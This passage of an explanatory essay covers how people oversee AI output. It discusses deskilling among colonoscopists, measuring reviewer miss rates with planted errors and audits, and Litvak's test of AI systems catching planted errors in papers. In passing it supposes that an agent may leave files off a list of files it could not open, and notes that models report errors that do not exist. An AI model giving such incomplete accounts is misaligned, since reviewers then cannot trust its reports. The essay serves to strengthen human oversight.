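A reviewer can judge an AI's work only as well as she knows the work herself, and she may lose that skill if the AI does most of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about this loss of skill in a 1983 paper that Green cites. Automation takes over the routine parts of a job, which keep people in practice, and leaves them with the difficult parts.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths. They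 compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational and had no comparison centre without AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods. Workload also seems to have grown, since the later period included another 734 examinations with AI, and tired doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for years. The doctors may instead have become used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention on days without them, and attention might recover faster than skill.

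The doctors were not checking an AI's output either, so the study doesn't measure how well they would have caught its mistakes. If a similar loss of skill did raise reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 30%, 15 of the errors made by the weaker AI in the table would get through instead of 10. The Minnesota law students are evidence against such a loss, since those who had used AI for research did better afterwards without it. A hospital or firm can find out whether its staff are losing or gaining skill by having them do some cases without AI and tracking their accuracy, which also keeps them in practice.

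### Measuring what reviewers miss

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers approve AI output, but a high approval rate is a poor measure of how well they check it. According to Green, some European guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that a decision is not really human. Reviewers who have to disagree more often to look independent may overrule more correct answers.

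An organisation can measure its reviewers' miss rate directly by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers miss, much as Evans and colleagues added mammograms to radiologists' normal workload. If reviewers miss 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

The planted errors have to be rare, or they will make reviewers unusually alert. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and adding 50 more would make errors six times as common. The organisation could instead plant five per 1,000 and reach 50 after 10,000 outputs. It also needs a reliable way to withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that no false dose reaches a patient.

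Planted errors are only as realistic as their designer makes them, but an audit finds the AI's real errors. In an audit, a second expert fully checks a random sample of approved outputs, ideally without knowing that anyone has approved them. The sample must be large when errors are rare. If 0.6% of approved outputs are wrong, as with the better AI in the table, an audit of 100 has only a 45% chance of finding any error, and an audit of 500 has a 95% chance. The expert should also check a sample of the outputs that reviewers rejected, because neither planted errors nor an audit of approved work measures how often reviewers turn right answers into wrong ones.

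### Limiting the volume and adding automatic checks

An organisation that knows its reviewers' miss rate can work out how much AI output they can handle. Suppose 5,000 outputs contain 50 errors, and reviewers miss 40 of them if they rush through everything. In the same time, they could read 1,000 outputs closely and miss only 20% of the errors in those. If the riskiest 1,000 contain 30 of the errors, reviewing only those lets through six, plus the 20 in the unread outputs, for a total of 26. The advantage depends on being able to tell which outputs are risky, and it would disappear if the errors were spread evenly.

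Automatic checks can cover the outputs that nobody reads. A program can look up every citation or run every test at any volume without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers refused. But a program finds only the faults that someone designed it to look for.

AI reviewers can look for a wider range of faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers by altering or deleting text. He used a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about causes. The AI models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he had to make them subtler.

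He then gave the papers to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

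The result also shows that AI reviewers are far from independent of one another. Litvak lists scores for eleven systems. If they had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed only about one planted error in 6,500. Instead, they all missed seven in 100. This is probably partly because several of the systems were versions of the same model, but even systems from different companies missed some of the same errors.

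Combining the systems also leaves people with a lot to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made more than 3,600, or about 360 per paper, though many presumably overlap. Litvak didn't measure how many comments were wrong. Some probably pointed to real flaws in the original papers, but he notes that models are known to report errors that don't exist. Anyone sorting through hundreds of comments will soon face the same shortage of time that made AI reviewers attractive. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors.

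The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and every participant they excluded. Without those statements, a reader should ask whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that gave the results they wanted.

A checklist can make some omissions easier to see. A journal can require authors to say where they registered their plans, so that a missing statement leaves an empty box. Software teams can require an agent to list every file it couldn't open. Because the agent may leave files off that list too, a simple program can compare it with the computer's record of failed commands and show the reviewer any discrepancies. A checklist helps only with omissions that someone anticipated, and it will often not cover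 a missing precedent or an untested assumption.
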